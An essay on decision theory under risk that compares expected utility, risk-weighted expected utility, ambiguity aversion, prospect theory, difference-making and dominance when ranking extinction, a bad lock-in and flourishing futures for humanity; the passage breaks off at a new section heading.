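Someone can be as cautious as Buchak thinks reasonable and still favour survival if she thinks that humanity has a one-in-three chance of flourishing and that flourishing is at least ten times as likely as a lock-in worth −1. This doesn't hold if she thinks flourishing is very unlikely, even if she is confident that a terrible lock-in is far less likely still.

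An earlier version of the argument, in Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), has only three outcomes: painless extinction within a generation, a trillion happy future lives and a trillion miserable ones. A £100 donation to the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the happy future by 0.0002 percentage points and that of the miserable one by 0.0001. The same donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers each by 0.0001. According to the post, even slightly risk-averse people will choose the Quiet End Foundation, but this depends on the starting probabilities, which aren't given. If the miserable future is very unlikely and the happy one has a 10% chance, the claim holds for any k above about 1.2. If the happy future instead has a 90% chance, k must be above 4.8, which is more than slight risk aversion. *Choosing a future for humanity* rejects the conclusion anyway and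 asks readers to find the mistake.

The formula for the risk function also matters. Suppose one birdwatcher's risk function is r(p) = p^1.5 and another's is r(p) = 0.41p + 0.59p². For both, an even chance of 100 new species is worth about 35 certain sightings. An 80% chance is worth about 72 to the first and 71 to the second, and a 10% chance is worth about 3 to the first and 5 to the second. Their choices between nature reserves would look much the same.

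The new function and the one with k = 1.5 diverge at tiny probabilities. A one-in-100,000 chance of ten million sightings is worth 100 certain sightings under EU and 41 with the new function, but only a third of one sighting with k = 1.5. In Pettigrew's model, the new function gives the happy future about 26 times the weight of the miserable one, so the moderately risk-averse donor supports the Happy Future Fund after all.

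REU permits both functions, so judging k = 1.5 to be moderate from choices with chances of 10%, 50% and 80% tells us little about how a moderately risk-averse person should treat a chance of one in 100,000. A defender of the argument would need to show that reasonable people discount small chances of great goods as steeply as the power function does. Some probably do, since many of us find it hard to care about a one-in-100,000 chance of anything, but that attitude is different from the ordinary caution that made REU attractive.

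### Pettigrew's own tests

Pettigrew's 1% chance of extinction is deliberately low, so he also considers the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, which covers existential catastrophes of every kind, and the one in fifty that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave in August 2022. For k of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead whatever the probability of extinction. It also stays ahead when a donation changes that probability by as little as one in ten million or as much as one in a hundred. This is because the condition above depends on neither the probability nor the size of the change.

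He then argues that counting animals and digital minds would add to both the happiness in the happy future and the suffering in the miserable one. Multiplying every utility by the same factor changes no ranking. He also doubts that including animals would improve the outlook, because the well-being of livestock has plummeted while that of humans has risen.

Art, science and other achievements could matter more, because if they are good in themselves, apart from the pleasure people take in them, they add value to the happy future without making the miserable one worse. At k = 1.5, the ranking holds if such goods multiply the value of the happy future by at most 2.5. At k = 1.6, the ranking holds even if they multiply that value by 8.

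One could also say that the existence of intelligent beings is good whatever their lives are like, which would add value to the miserable future too. Pettigrew accepts that this view could reverse the ranking, but finds the view implausible. He argues that we value humanity for what it can do, such as making art and caring for one another, and that people in the miserable future never do those things. He gives a similar answer to appeals to people's wish for humanity to continue, and to what we owe past generations for their sacrifices. He says that people want, and earlier generations hoped for, a future that is good on balance.

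The result is less stable when donations improve the future as well as prolong it. Suppose both charities spend some of the money on making good futures more likely if humanity survives. They multiply the odds of the mediocre future relative to the miserable one by n, and those of the happy future relative to the miserable one by 2n. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund overtakes the Quiet End Foundation almost as soon as n rises above 1. At k = 1.7, it does so only when n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it is still behind at n = 9. Pettigrew concludes that, for someone with k = 2, longtermists would have to shift their efforts very dramatically towards improving the future.

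The value of the mediocre future receives less attention in the debate. This future has 99% of the probability but is worth only ten years of the happy one. If it lasts a billion years with the same population, a year of life in it is worth about a third of a second of life in the happy future. Small changes to this value can change which option ranks first. At k = 1.5, lowering the risk of extinction ranks first if the mediocre future is worth seventy years of the happy one. If it is worth two hundred years, lowering the risk ranks first even at k = 50.

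The mediocre future matters so much because a risk-averse chooser gives nearly full weight to an outcome that is almost certain. Even when she gives almost no weight to the happy future, she still cares about a modest good that is very likely to follow from survival. One could restore the reversal by adding mildly bad futures, which the model leaves out, and making them about as likely as the mildly good ones. But one would then have to argue that, apart from the two extremes, humanity's prospects are worth next to nothing, which most people who worry about a terrible lock-in do not believe.

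### Preventing the lock-in directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, accept for the sake of argument that we should be significantly risk-averse, but deny that we should therefore favour extinction. Someone who wants to avoid a miserable future can work on the threats that would cause it, such as permanent totalitarianism, factory farming and war. It is better to shift a given amount of probability from misery to a mediocre or happy future than to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk.

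In the example from the start of this section, moving ten percentage points of option A's probability from lock-in to flourishing gives an REU of 0.30 at k = 2, while moving them to extinction gives 0.17. Option B, which also gives up twelve points of flourishing, reaches only 0.04. Option A could match that by moving just 1.4 points from lock-in to flourishing.

The contrast is sharper in Pettigrew's model, where the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion because it cannot choose which futures it prevents. For every unit of probability it removes from the miserable future, it removes about a hundred from the happy one and nearly ten million from the mediocre one. Any charity that could directly lower the probability of the miserable future by one in a trillion, for the same money, would do better at every level of risk aversion.

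The comparison assumes that direct work can achieve this. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge that someone might doubt it, since the threats are difficult to eliminate and could return over a long future, whereas extinction is permanent. They reply that any realistic attempt to cause extinction would raise the risk of misery. People would not go along with it voluntarily, so it would probably involve violence, unlike the peaceful and painless extinction in the model. If the attempt failed, the survivors would be left in a worse world.

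The risk of side effects seems decisive against acting on the argument. On Pettigrew's figures, the Quiet End Foundation's only benefit is to reduce the chance of misery by one in a trillion. If side effects of its work raised that chance by the same amount, its only net effect would be to make good futures less likely, which no attitude to risk could favour. Nobody could be confident of keeping the increase below one in a trillion.

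Neither reply refutes REU's ranking of the options in the model. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede in a note that earlier extinction might be better than later extinction "if these were the options", and maintain only that these aren't our options. They also use a two-planet example to argue that risk aversion can weaken the case for delaying extinction to gain useful abilities. Anyone who thinks a correct theory of choice could never rank a peaceful extinction above survival on odds like Pettigrew's still has a reason to reject REU, or at least the power function with k = 1.5.

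The replies also leave part of the practical conclusion unrefuted. On Pettigrew's numbers, a risk-averse donor ranks the Happy Future Fund below doing nothing, and she can keep her money without any dangerous plan. The money may be better spent on direct work to prevent lock-in. But once she has funded as much of that work as she usefully can, she still has to decide whether lowering the risk of extinction does any good.

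The best answer to her is that the two risks are often connected. As Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out, advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone, so work that makes AI safer could reduce the chance of a miserable future as well as the chance of extinction. Pettigrew's basic model assumes that preventing extinction makes every surviving future more likely in the same proportion, which excludes this possibility. If preventing extinction doesn't raise the overall probability of misery, it ranks above doing nothing at every k. In the model, the Happy Future Fund would meet this condition by making misery, given survival, less likely by only about one part in a hundred thousand. No existing forecasting method could detect a change that small, and without it the donor at k = 1.5 ranks the fund below doing nothing.

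## How do other alternatives to expected utility rank the same options?

REU keeps EU's probabilities but makes each outcome's weight also depend on its rank. Among the other alternatives to EU, some don't assign each outcome a single probability, some measure outcomes from a reference point, and one counts only the difference the chooser makes. We can compare the theories by the highest extinction risk q at which each still ranks the gamble above a lock-in worth 0.5, halfway between extinction and flourishing. That limit is 50% under EU and 29% under REU with k = 2.

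### When nobody knows the extinction risk

Suppose experts disagree about the gamble, and a chooser can say only that q lies between 10% and 60%. EU requires her to pick one number. If she picks the midpoint, 35%, the gamble is worth 0.65 and she should take it. Many philosophers deny that she has to pick one. Buchak compares her to someone planning a day at the beach whose forecasters give different probabilities of hot weather, and who sees no reason simply to average them.

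Maximin expected utility ranks each option by its lowest expected utility across the range of probabilities. The gamble's expected utility is 0.9 if q is 10% and 0.4 if q is 60%, so it counts as 0.4 and ranks below the lock-in.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from a set of axioms in 1989. Under their uncertainty-aversion axiom, as set out in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023), a person who finds two options equally good must like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. The axiom's appeal is easiest to see when she has two dangerous routes to flourishing. If one scientific model is right, the first route carries a 10% risk of extinction and the second a 60% risk. If a rival model is right, the figures swap. Each route alone has a worst case of 0.4, so she refuses both. But if she picks the route by tossing a coin, the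 risk is 35% on either model. This plan is worth 0.65 and beats the lock-in, because it protects her against having trusted the wrong model.

A less extreme rule puts a weight α on the worst case and the remaining weight on the best. (Buchak uses α for the weight on the best case.) The gamble is then worth 0.4α + 0.9(1 − α), or 0.9 − 0.5α, which is above 0.5 whenever α is below 0.8. An α above 0.5 counts as ambiguity-averse, so a fairly ambiguity-averse person can still take the gamble. Adding risk aversion lowers that threshold. Buchak suggests applying the same weights to the lowest and highest REU. At k = 2 those are 0.16 and 0.81, and the gamble ranks higher only if α is below about 0.48.

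Aversion to ambiguity favours the option with the better-known odds, which could be the gamble rather than the lock-in. Suppose the gamble has a known 55% risk of extinction, while the lock-in has an unknown chance, between zero and 20%, of failing to prevent extinction. The gamble is worth 0.45 and the lock-in is worth between 0.40 and 0.50, so the gamble ranks first under maximin.

Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can also rank the same options differently. In one of Buchak's examples, a very bad event has a value of −100, the ordinary outcome 0 and a very good event 100, and three programmes each add one unit of expected utility. The first makes the ordinary outcome slightly better for certain, the second, which she calls existential insurance, lowers the chance of the bad event by one percentage point, and the third, an existential lottery ticket, raises the chance of the good event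 by one point. A risk-averse person ranks the insurance first and the lottery ticket last. If the insurance and the lottery ticket might each change the probability by anything from zero to two points, someone who is averse to ambiguity but not to risk prefers the certain improvement to both and is indifferent between them. Work that might make a dangerous gamble safer is a kind of existential insurance, so risk aversion counts in its favour, but for someone averse to ambiguity, doubts about whether it works count against it.

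The weak point of these rules is their dependence on the range. If the chooser dismissed her most pessimistic expert and the top of the range fell from 60% to 49%, the gamble's worst case would rise to 0.51, and maximin would favour it. Lowering the bottom of the range from 10% to nearly zero would change nothing. The decision then depends entirely on which pessimistic experts she includes, and the rule doesn't specify how to choose them.

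### Gains over extinction or losses from flourishing

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published cumulative prospect theory in 1992 to describe how people choose, without claiming that they should choose that way. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A gain of size x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of the same size hurts 2.25 times as much. People also replace each probability p with the weight

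w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These numbers are the medians that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from their subjects' choices. A 50% chance has a weight of 0.42 if it is a chance of a gain and 0.45 if it is a chance of a loss.

The reference point could be extinction, which makes everything else a gain, or flourishing, which makes everything else a loss. It could also be the lock-in.

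| Reference point | Lock-in | Gamble at q = 50% | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.54 | 0.42 | 29% |
| The lock-in | 0 | −0.33 | 21% |
| Flourishing | −1.22 | −1.02 | 64% |

All three rows describe the same futures with the same probabilities. At q = 50%, someone who thinks of the lock-in as saving half of a good future will refuse the gamble, while someone who thinks of it as losing half will take it. People who already live under the lock-in would be the most cautious, because for them the gamble mixes a gain with a loss, and a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain.

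This dependence on description is the main reason not to use the theory as a guide, but the theory does bear on how far to trust intuitions about such cases. A reader who recoils from risking extinction to escape a lock-in may be responding partly to wording that presents survival as something we already have.

Prospect theory also treats small chances very differently from REU with a power function. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the one-in-100,000 chance of a happy future in Pettigrew's model gets a weight about 90 times its probability, whereas his donor with k = 1.5 gives it a weight about one three-hundredth of its probability. If ordinary people overweight tiny chances of great goods, their caution doesn't involve the steep discount behind Pettigrew's result.

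The evidence for weighting probabilities by rank is in dispute. *Prospect theory in betweenness form for binary lotteries* shows that a rival family of theories produces numerically almost the same pattern for gambles with two outcomes that are both gains or both losses. Those theories obey a principle called betweenness, which REU violates.

### Weighting outcomes by how bad they are

Betweenness requires someone who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent to choosing between them by coin flip. Under REU with k = 2, a person is indifferent between the lock-in and a gamble with a 29% extinction risk. If she flips a coin to choose between them, she faces a 15% chance of extinction, a 50% chance of the lock-in and a 35% chance of flourishing. The REU of the coin flip is 0.5 × 0.854² + 0.5 × 0.354², or about 0.43. She therefore ranks it below both options, even though its extinction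 risk is halfway between theirs.

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, argue that betweenness is a compelling requirement that philosophers have overlooked. Buchak's defence of comparing whole plans can be used here too, since the coin creates a new prospect with its own range of possible outcomes. But the result is still awkward for a government that starts a project without knowing whether it will end in the lock-in or the gamble. Like the person with the coin, the government would dislike the project even though it had no objection to either of those endings.

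Betweenness is weaker than independence. Every lottery over extinction, the lock-in and flourishing can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with lines joining lotteries that a person finds equally good. As *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) explains, betweenness requires these lines to be straight, while independence also requires them to be parallel. Under REU, the lines can bend.

Williamson and Bottomley recommend weighted-linear utility, which keeps the lines straight but lets their slopes vary. Each outcome has a utility u and also a weight w, and the value of an option is

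(p₁w₁u₁ + … + pₙwₙuₙ) / (p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ)

If all the weights are equal, the theory reduces to expected utility. If extinction has a weight of 2 and flourishing a weight of 1, the gamble is worth (1 − q)/(1 + q), which is above 0.5 when q is below one third. The weight of the lock-in cancels out as long as the lock-in is certain.

Faruk Gul's disappointment aversion, a related theory, gives the same limit. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) explains that both theories belong to the betweenness family. Gul's rule gives the extra weight to any outcome worse than the gamble's overall value. Extinction is such an outcome here, so it counts double if such outcomes do.

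Weighted-linear utility lets caution depend on the stakes. Under REU, the same risk function applies whether the stakes are loose change or the future of humanity. Someone who refuses every extinction risk above 10% to escape a lock-in worth 0.1 must therefore be extremely cautious about birdwatching too. With weighted-linear utility, she can be nearly risk-neutral about birdwatching and give extinction 81 times the weight of flourishing, which produces the same 10% limit. A weight of 81 still needs a defence, but it doesn't commit her to absurd choices about nature reserves.

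Some choices of weights rank a worse outcome above an equally likely better one. Suppose extinction has a weight of 5, the lock-in 3 and flourishing 1, and that humanity is almost certain to go extinct. A 1% chance of the lock-in is then worth 0.0030, while a 1% chance of flourishing is worth only 0.0020. To avoid this when the lock-in is worth 0.5, its weight must be no more than twice that of flourishing.

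Choices in which the lock-in is uncertain also depend on its weight. Under REU with k = 2, the earlier coin, which brings flourishing on heads and the chosen option on tails, raised the highest acceptable risk from 29% to 42%. Under weighted-linear utility, with weights of 2 for extinction and 1 for flourishing, the coin raises the limit from 33% to 35% if the lock-in has a weight of 1.5 and lowers it to 29% if the lock-in has a weight of 1. We can't learn which weight is right from a straight choice between the two options, and it is hard to see how else we could. This seems to me the theory's most serious gap as a guide to choices about humanity's future.

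### Caring about the difference one makes

The theories so far rank whole futures. Some people care instead about what their own action changes, and are averse to the risk that it achieves nothing or does harm. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* uses a version of this idea that Laura Duffy devised with her colleague Hayley Clatterbuck. This version applies Buchak's formula to the difference between what happens after an action and what would have happened without it.

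The ranking then depends on which option is the default. If the lock-in is already in place, starting the gamble improves the future by 0.5 with probability 1 − q and worsens it by 0.5 with probability q. At k = 2, this is worth −0.5 + (1 − q)², which is positive only when q is below 29%. If the gamble is already under way, imposing the lock-in improves the future by 0.5 if the gamble would have ended in extinction and worsens it by 0.5 if it would have ended in flourishing. At k = 2, this is worth −0.5 + q², which is positive only when q is above 71%.

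So she leaves things as they are whenever the extinction risk is between 29% and 71%. She keeps the lock-in if it is already in place, and she lets the gamble run if someone else has started it. In this range, two governments with the same values, probabilities and attitudes to risk would choose opposite futures if one started from the lock-in and the other from the gamble. Under EU and ordinary REU, the starting point doesn't affect the choice.

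*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) shows that such preferences can lead someone to choose an option that is worse in a very strong sense. Suppose the current plan has a 50% risk of extinction, an alternative has a 45% risk, and the two plans never fail in the same circumstances. Switching saves humanity with probability 50%, destroys it with probability 45% and changes nothing otherwise. At k = 2, the switch scores −1 + 0.55² + 0.5², or about −0.45, so a person who is averse to making things worse keeps the current plan even though it has the higher risk of extinction.

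The choice violates stochasticism, the principle that what one may choose should depend only on the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The difference-making chooser also cares about which circumstances produce which outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists stochasticism among the foundations of EU.

Greaves and colleagues also find that people who each try to avoid a failed contribution can do badly as a group. For example, a hundred donors might each choose between adding one unit of value for certain and an independent even chance of adding three. At k = 2 the even chance is worth only 0.75, so they all take the certain unit and together add 100. If they had all gambled, they would have added about 150 on average, with a more than 99.9% chance of exceeding 100. This problem matters more for charity than for a single choice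 about humanity's future, where there is no large group of independent gambles to average out.

Greaves and colleagues hold that true benevolence is most fundamentally a desire that the world be better. In *Better difference-making views*, St Jules (2024) is sympathetic to difference-making but objects to giving an option special status because it is the default. He adds that almost any action could backfire through remote side effects, which would count against doing anything at all. He allows that reluctance to cause harm may produce better results in practice, since people who aim only at the best consequences can underrate cooperation and social norms.

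Two of his repairs give different results here. In the first, the chooser sorts the possible results of each option from worst to best before comparing the options. This removes the absurd preference for the 50% risk over the 45% risk, but it doesn't change the gap between 29% and 71%, because the lock-in is worth the same in every circumstance. In the second, she scores each option against the other and subtracts one score from the other. With the k = 2 formula, the gamble's score minus the lock-in's is (1 − q)² − q², or 1 − 2q, which is positive whenever q is below 50%. Her choice no longer depends on which option is the default, but this repair also removes her risk aversion, so she ranks the two options as EU does.

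I think difference-making is best understood as a view about responsibility. Many people would feel that a government that started the gamble and lost had acted worse than one that merely failed to stop it. That could be a reason for the government not to gamble, but it doesn't show that the lock-in is the better prospect for the people who will live with the result.

### What the rest of the universe has to do with it

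Stochastic dominance is a principle so modest that nearly every theory of rational choice respects it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) illustrates this with two tickets for a coin toss, one paying $1 on heads and the other paying $2 on tails. The tails ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, but it dominates because it offers the same chance of winning at least $1 and a greater chance of winning $2.

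Tarsney proposes that dominance could be the only requirement of rational choice, so that a person may choose any option that no other option dominates. In the bare case, neither option dominates at any q between 0 and 100%, because the gamble is more likely to reach 1 and the lock-in is more likely to reach 0.5. A person could therefore refuse a 1% risk of extinction or accept a 99% risk. *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) calls it absurd to replace expected value with a theory on which neither option is better whenever neither dominates.

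Tarsney answers that we have left out the value our choice doesn't affect. A young person choosing a pension fund cares about her total wealth at retirement, which also depends on assets outside the fund. Someone who cares about the total value in the universe is in a similar position, since she doesn't know how much good or bad there is beyond her influence. Once we add this unknown background value to every outcome, one option can come to dominate the other.

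For any total T, choosing the gamble over the lock-in helps reach T if the background falls short of it by between 0.5 and 1 and humanity flourishes. It hurts if the background falls short by less than 0.5 and humanity goes extinct. When the background is very uncertain, these two ranges are about equally likely, so the gamble has the better chance of reaching every total if flourishing is sufficiently more likely than extinction.

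How close this comes to EU depends on how uncertain the background is. The figures below are for a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and has exponential tails. Uncertainty here means the width of the range that contains the middle half of the probability.

| Width of the middle half (flourishing = 1) | Gamble required when q is below | Lock-in required when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
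| 1.4 | 38% | 62% |
| 14 | 49% | 51% |

Between the two limits, either choice is permissible. If the distribution were normal, with tails that thin out faster than exponentially, neither option would dominate at any q between 0 and 100%.

For choices about a few lives, the background uncertainty is plainly large enough to bring dominance close to EU, but it may not be for a gamble with humanity's whole future. Pettigrew's long happy future contains 10¹⁹ years of very happy life. A background uncertainty of a billion lives, each a hundred years long, would be only a hundred-millionth of that, and dominance would rule out almost nothing. For the background to be large enough, the chooser has to be uncertain about the fortunes of other civilisations on a comparable scale. Such uncertainty is reasonable, since nobody knows how large the universe is or how much life it contains. But somebody who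 cares only about humanity can't appeal to other civilisations, and the gamble puts at stake nearly everything she cares about.

The background must also be independent of the outcome of the choice, but some of our uncertainty about it is not. For example, we may be unsure whether digital minds can be happy, and the answer could raise or lower the value of humanity's future and of alien civilisations together. Only the uncertainty that remains once we hold the answers to such questions fixed counts in Tarsney's argument. I doubt anyone can say whether that remaining uncertainty is several times as large as the value of human flourishing.

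If it is, the consequences for risk aversion are considerable. Tarsney points out that REU respects stochastic dominance, so a risk-averse chooser must accept any gamble that dominates. Buchak concedes this for charitable giving. With the widest background in the table, even someone with a very high k would have to take the gamble at an extinction risk of 48%, although she might have refused it at 5% without that background. But ambiguity would remain. If q could be anything from 10% to 60%, the gamble dominates at one end of the range and the lock-in at the other.

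### What happens when the theories meet real projects

Rethink Priorities applied several of these rules to estimates of what a charitable donation achieves, including donations to two imaginary projects for reducing existential risk. The risky project did more good on average than the conservative one, but it was less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Duffy modelled each project twice, with benefits lasting either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

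With the longer period, $1,000 given to the risky project was worth at least 100,000 units under expected value, where a unit is roughly one year of healthy human life. The same sum given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, was worth at least 10 units. The risky project stayed far ahead under REU, at more than 10,000 risk-weighted units. When Duffy added a higher degree of ambiguity aversion to REU, the risky project became worse than doing nothing, while the conservative project remained well above zero.

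Under moderate difference-making risk aversion, both projects were worse than doing nothing, because such a project usually prevents no catastrophe and sometimes causes one. Very little caution is enough for this result. Suppose someone would give up saving ten people for certain to gamble on saving a thousand only if the gamble had at least a 3% chance of success. An EU follower would require 1%. In the model, the more cautious person would support none of the existential-risk projects. With a power function, her k is only about 1.3, less than the 1.5 that Pettigrew calls moderate.

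Weighted-linear utility also ranked the longer-lasting projects below doing nothing, but this depended on what the weights were applied to. Duffy applied them to the difference a donation makes, because estimating the total value of the world seemed intractable. Applying them to whole futures, as in the calculations above, could give a different ranking.

Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the numbers are uncertain, since many inputs are guesses and the model counts only direct effects. The model also treats existential catastrophe as a loss of the future's value and leaves out futures worse than extinction. That helps explain why these projects did well under REU, since extinction was among the worst results the model allowed. With a terrible lock-in among the possible futures, REU could favour the opposite, as it did in Pettigrew's model. The more robust finding is that the kind of risk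 aversion mattered at least as much as the amount. Cautious people who fear the worst futures would fund the risky project, but those who fear wasting their money would not.

### The verdicts side by side

The third column uses a known extinction risk of 40%, except in the two rows for ambiguity, where q lies between 10% and 60%.

| Theory | Highest acceptable extinction risk | Choice | Main objection |
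|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 50% | Gamble | Forbids Allais's pattern of choices |
| REU, k = 2 | 29% | Lock-in | Breaks independence and betweenness |
| Maximin expected utility | 50% at the top of the range | Lock-in | Depends on the gloomiest estimate admitted |
| Weight α on the worst case | Depends on α and the range | Gamble if α is below 0.8 | Depends on the ends of the range |
| Prospect theory, from extinction | 29% | Lock-in | Depends on the description |
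| Prospect theory, from the lock-in | 21% | Lock-in | Depends on the description |
| Prospect theory, from flourishing | 64% | Gamble | Depends on the description |
| Weighted-linear, extinction counts double | 33% | Lock-in | Little guidance on the weights |
| Difference-making, k = 2, lock-in in place | 29% | Lock-in | Can favour dominated options |
| Difference-making, k = 2, gamble under way | 71% | Gamble | Can favour dominated options |
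| Stochastic dominance, no background | None | Either | Leaves most choices open |
| Stochastic dominance, widest background above | 51% (gamble required below 49%) | Gamble | Needs a vast, independent background |

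## Does the ranking hold when choices come in sequence and more can be learned?

Extinction and lock-in both leave humanity unable to choose again. A government that postpones the decision keeps its current options, and it may learn more about the odds or find a safer route to flourishing. This is the usual argument for delay, and under EU it holds whenever waiting itself does no harm. Under REU it can fail, because a risk-averse chooser may prefer acting at once to waiting, even if waiting would give her more information or more options.

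### Why free information never hurts under EU

Suppose the lock-in is worth 0.70 and the gamble has a 70% chance of success, so an EU follower is indifferent between them. She can run a free test first. Half the time the gamble passes the test and its chance of success rises to 72%; otherwise the chance drops to 68%. She will gamble after a pass, which is worth 0.72, and take the lock-in after a fail, which is worth 0.70. Before the test, this plan is worth 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.71, so the test adds 0.01.

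A free test can never lower the expected utility of her choice. After each result, she picks the best option given that result, which by her own estimate is at least as good as the one she would have picked without the test. The expected utility of taking the test and then choosing is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each result, so it can't be lower either. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, notes that Janina Hosiasson published this theorem in 1931, long before Good's better-known paper.

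The theorem is about averages, so a true result can still mislead. In Pettigrew's example, someone is deciding whether to go out, which she would enjoy in sunshine, like less in wind and hate in rain. She correctly learns that it isn't raining and goes out, but it is windy and she would have been happier at home. An EU follower accepts this risk because helpful results outweigh misleading ones on average, provided that getting the result does little harm. In the first example, if waiting for the result carried an extinction risk of more than about 1.4%, an EU follower would do better to choose at once.

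### A test that a risk-averse chooser would refuse

Now suppose the lock-in is worth 0.5, k is 2, and the test is the same. Without the test, the gamble scores 0.70² = 0.49, so the chooser takes the lock-in, which scores 0.50. After a pass, the gamble would score 0.72² = 0.52 and she would choose it, but after a fail it would score 0.46 and she would take the lock-in.

Before the test, this plan has a 14% chance of extinction, a 50% chance of lock-in and a 36% chance of flourishing. Its REU is 0.5 × 0.86² + 0.5 × 0.36², or about 0.43, so she would rather not run the test.

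| Plan | Extinction | Lock-in | Flourishing | REU (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in, no test | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.500 |
| Gamble, no test | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.490 |
| Weak test, gamble after a pass | 14% | 50% | 36% | 0.435 |
| Perfect test, gamble if it would succeed | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.745 |

The trouble comes from the lock-in that follows a fail. Before the test, this lock-in fills the middle half of her range of outcomes. Extinction occupies the worst 14%, with a weight of 0.26, and flourishing the best 36%, with a weight of only 0.13. After a pass, that lock-in is no longer possible, and the weights become 0.48 for extinction and 0.52 for flourishing. She would then accept an extinction risk of up to 29%, but when she considers the whole plan before the test, she approves of gambling after a pass only if the risk will then be below 18%. The risk after a pass is 28%, so she would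 take a gamble that she disapproves of beforehand.

A more informative test avoids this problem. If the gamble has a 50% chance of passing the test, she welcomes the test only if the result would raise or lower the gamble's chance of success by more than about 12 percentage points. A test that moves the chance by less than 0.7 points never changes her choice, so it does no harm. She refuses tests in between because they can change her choice but are too weak to make her safe.

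She would always accept a perfect test, though nobody can run one on a gamble with humanity's future. She would learn whether the gamble would succeed, then gamble and flourish if it would, or take the lock-in if it wouldn't. Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, shows that this holds for any theory that never ranks one option below another when it is at least as good in every case. With perfect information, she gets the best available outcome in each case, so no plan made without it can do better in any case.

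### How general the problem is

Wakker (1988) proves in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that anyone who violates independence will refuse free information in some situation. The earlier coin flip, in which heads brings flourishing and tails brings the chosen option, shows how the proof works. At k = 2, the chooser prefers the gamble to the lock-in before the flip, by 0.640 to 0.625, but prefers the lock-in once she knows the coin has landed tails. If someone offers to show her the coin before she commits, she can foresee that she would choose the lock-in on tails, which gives her the plan worth 0.625. She therefore declines to look and keeps the plan worth 0.640.

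Refusing information leads her to gamble here, whereas refusing the test led her to choose the lock-in. Risk aversion therefore doesn't consistently favour either option when more information is available.

Aversion to ambiguity creates the same difficulty. The earlier follower of maximin expected utility assigns a value of 0.65 to letting a coin pick between two dangerous routes to flourishing, provided she commits in advance. If she can see the coin before committing, she faces a single route with a worst case of 0.40 and chooses the lock-in at 0.50 instead, so she too would prefer not to see the coin first.

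Wakker accepts that people avoid information for ordinary reasons, such as fear of bad news or a wish to escape responsibility. He would count those reasons as part of the outcomes, which leaves EU intact. The choosers above refuse information only because of how their theory ranks the plans.

Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) defends such refusals by pointing to the risk of misleading evidence. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) describes evidence as misleading when it justifies an action that turns out worse than the one you would have taken without it. In the test example, there is a 14% chance that a pass leads the chooser to extinction instead of the lock-in, and a 36% chance that it leads her to flourishing instead. An EU follower who started with the lock-in would welcome that exchange, but someone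 who gives the worst cases extra weight may not.

The defence shows that the refusal is coherent. It is less persuasive to someone who doubts that the extra weight is rational, because that weight is what makes a 14% chance of being misled outweigh a 36% chance of being helped. And after a pass, the chooser herself would judge the gamble better on all her evidence.

Buchak also suggests that refusing evidence could serve a person's practical aims and still be a failure in her pursuit of the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that REU doesn't allow this compromise, because evidence can make beliefs less accurate, so a risk-averse person who cared only about accuracy would sometimes avoid it too.

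### When a new ability makes things worse

Waiting can also bring new powers, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that these can lower REU too. Their deliberately unrealistic example has two planets. There is a 70% chance that every civilisation becomes a utopia, worth 100, and a 30% chance that every one becomes a dystopia, worth −100. An extinct planet is worth 0. At k = 2, letting one civilisation continue has an REU of −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so a risk-averse humanity would prefer extinction.

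Humanity can go extinct now, or wait and try to develop the technology to reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there. The technology has an even chance of working. If humanity goes extinct now, the other planet faces the original gamble, which has an REU of −2. If humanity waits, the other planet has a 15% chance of dystopia and a 35% chance of utopia, and there is a 50% chance that both planets end up extinct. The REU of waiting is −100 × (1 − 0.85²) + 100 × 0.35² = −15.5.

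Waiting ranks far lower, even though it might allow humanity to stop a gamble it considers unacceptable. The technology would halve the probability of each extreme, but it would cut the weight of dystopia from 0.51 to 0.28 and that of utopia from 0.49 to 0.12. Utopia loses three quarters of its weight because a likely middle outcome now ranks below it. Buchak's defence doesn't apply, since Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's chooser learns nothing that could mislead her about which future is coming.

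The same arithmetic applies to a gamble that has already begun. Suppose it has a 30% risk of extinction, and there is an even chance that governments will develop an emergency brake, which would stop the gamble by imposing a lock-in worth 0.5. At k = 2 the gamble alone is worth 0.49, so they would use the brake if they had it. But the gamble with an even chance of a brake is worth only 0.42, so a risk-averse government would give something up to prevent the brake's invention. An EU follower would value the gamble at 0.70 and let it run, so the brake would do her no harm.

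### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

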